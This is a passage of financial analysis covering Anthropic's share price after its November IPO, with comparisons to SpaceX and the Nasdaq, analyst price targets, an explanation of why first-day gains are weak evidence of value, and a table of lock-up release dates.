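Traders on unofficial markets had expected a rise of about 25% to 27%. The first trade on 19 November, at $111.50, was 34% above the IPO price, compared with 11% for SpaceX in June. The shares rose to $115.10, then fell quickly and were at $96 by 12:17 p.m. in New York.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). SpaceX had closed its first day up 19%, after a smaller gain than Anthropic's at the opening. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the first trade had lost 13% by the close.

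The wider market also rose and then fell. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.5% soon after trading began that morning, and Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom had gained before the open. Later in the day Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron lost their gains, and major US indexes fell to seven-month lows. The Guardian, which Stan cites, attributed the fall to worries about the outlook for AI. Asian markets dropped as much as 4% the next morning.

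Some funds may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, which would help explain why chip shares fell during the company's successful debut. None of the reports establishes this, and worry about AI spending had already been pushing the same shares down for six weeks.

### The share price up to early December

| Date | Anthropic's shares | Change from $83 | The wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
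| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | Nasdaq Composite up in early trading |
| 19 November, close | Just above $97 | +17% | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% | Asian markets down by up to 4% |
| 23 November | Fell further | Not reported | Nasdaq 100 up about 5.8% |
| 2 December | Above $100, up 34% in a week | At least +20% | Nasdaq 100 near 27,459 |
| 3 December, early afternoon | $119.68, after a record $123.18 | +44% | Some cybersecurity shares up |

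On 20 November, the shares fell to 21% below the previous day's opening price. Investors who had received shares in the IPO still had a small gain.

On 23 November the Nasdaq 100 rose about 5.8% after news that Huang was returning to Nvidia. AI infrastructure companies surged, but Anthropic fell. In *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, Moadel (2026) looked for the reason in two disclosures from the prospectus, Anthropic's governance and the number of shares that holders would soon be free to sell. Both were public before the IPO, so they don't explain why the shares fell that day. A simpler explanation is that Huang's return was good news for Nvidia and its suppliers but had little to do with Anthropic's business.

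The day's gain implies that the Nasdaq 100 ended the previous week near 25,240, about 19% below its October record, so Anthropic went public close to the index's low for the autumn. By 2 December the index had recovered to about 12% below the record.

Anthropic's shares recovered much faster. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, reported on 2 December that they were back above $100. The shares may well have been below the IPO price of $83 in late November, because a 34% rise from that price would have taken them to $111. The Nasdaq 100 gained only about 3% between 23 November and 2 December, so most of the rise was specific to Anthropic. Moadel cites favorable analysts and the coming launch of futures on the shares, but no single piece of news that would explain a rise that large.

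The shares reached a record $123.18 on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) connects the record with news about cryptography. Technology companies were pushing for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and US agencies had said that recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. It is not obvious why this news would make Anthropic more valuable, and the shares had already been rising for a week. The article also calls $119.68 the closing price, but it was published about three hours before the market closed, so the figure is probably an early-afternoon price.

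Callie Cox, an investment strategist at Plancorp, had said that the IPO would be an important barometer of investors' appetite for AI. It was a poor one in its first two weeks, as Anthropic's shares fell with the market on 20 November, fell on 23 November while the market rose sharply, and then rose by a third in a week when the Nasdaq 100 moved little.

### What analysts thought the shares were worth

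Analysts at firms that had not helped to sell the shares could publish ratings immediately. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Needham rated the shares a buy on 19 November with a price target of $150. The average target across five buy ratings was about $116. If Needham was one of the five, the other four averaged about $107.50, below the price of the first trade. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global began covering the company without a rating or a target.

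By 3 December the shares had passed these analysts' average target of $116, so the analysts had to either raise their targets or accept that the shares no longer looked cheap. By contrast, the research firm New Constructs had said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $11 for each existing share, which is less than a tenth of the price on 3 December.

The five buy ratings are a small, early sample of analyst opinion. Anthropic's 22 underwriting banks include most of the large Wall Street firms, and by custom their analysts wait 25 days after an IPO before they publish, so their ratings are due in mid-December. Investors will have reason to read those ratings with some care, since the banks earned fees from selling the shares.

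### Why a first-day rise is weak evidence of value

The IPO covered 8.4% of Anthropic's existing shares. Most other shareholders had agreed not to sell yet, so trading in a small fraction of the company's shares set the first-day price.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and sells 84 of them to the most optimistic investors in the market, who think a share is worth $110. The owners of the other 916 would sell at $90, but they have promised not to sell yet, so the shares trade at $110. Once those owners are free to sell, the price moves toward $90, without any change in the business.

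In the meantime, people who think the price is too high can't easily bet against the shares. To do that, they have to borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later. In the first days after an IPO, there are few shares to borrow, and lenders charge more for them.

Rationing also pushes the price up. An investor who wanted $600 million of Anthropic shares and received $100 million may buy more as soon as trading opens. Underwriters expect this and usually set the IPO price somewhat below what they think the market will pay, so that their clients make a gain. Anthropic's 17% gain was close to the 19% average in Jay Ritter's data.

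Anthropic sold 1.1 billion shares at $83, and at $97 the same shares would have raised about $15 billion more. It probably could not have sold that many at $97. The banks also had a strong reason to be careful. Jack Selby of the venture firm Copper Sky had warned that a weak IPO could hurt sentiment toward all AI shares.

Trading on the first day was still more informative than at many IPOs, because investors traded 857 million shares and some of Anthropic's staff could sell immediately. Insiders at most companies have to wait about six months. The staff's selling may be part of the reason the price fell from $111.50 to $97, but Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, notes that nobody outside the company can yet tell how many of them sold.

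The higher price in December has the same weakness. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the week of the IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an interest in saying so, because he wants to sell AI shares himself. But if he is right, part of Anthropic's price reflects a scarcity that will ease on dates already known.

### When staff and early investors may sell

Anthropic's existing shareholders signed lock-up agreements, which bar them from selling for a certain time after the IPO. These restrictions end in stages, whereas many companies lift theirs on a single day, which can put a large number of shares on the market at once.

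| Date | Shares newly free to sell | Total that can trade | Part of the 13.4 billion existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 315 million, besides the 1,127 million sold in the IPO | 1.44 billion | 11% |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 13% |
| 5 January | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 15% |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 18% |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 21% |
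| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 33% |

The 315 million shares in the first release belonged to current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. This group could sell up to 10% of its locked-up holdings. The releases from 15 December include Class A and Class N shares, so they probably cover outside investors too. Each release is subject to caps and other conditions, and the figures are the most that holders may sell.

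After the annual results, more shares leave lock-up about every two weeks following each earnings report, until none remain. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than the 13.4 billion that exist, because they include shares that employees and lenders may receive later.

Kramer expects the growing supply of shares to put downward pressure on the price over the next year. The number of tradable shares will almost double by 2 February and roughly triple after the annual results. At $119.68, the 303 million shares due on 15 December are worth about $36 billion, and the 1.7 billion due after the results are worth over $200 billion.

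However, investors have known the release schedule since before the IPO, so buyers who expect the price to fall in December can already offer less in November. Holders who are free to sell may also prefer to keep their shares. SpaceX's experience is mildly reassuring. Its first release, in August, more than doubled the number of tradable shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. In late October SpaceX still traded almost 10% above its IPO price.

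Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply within six months of its IPO, even before the sell-off that followed the midterm elections. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* notes that employees who held on to their shares lost money along with IPO investors. Anthropic's employees must choose whether to hold or sell several times this winter. If more of them sell early, the market will have to absorb more shares at once.
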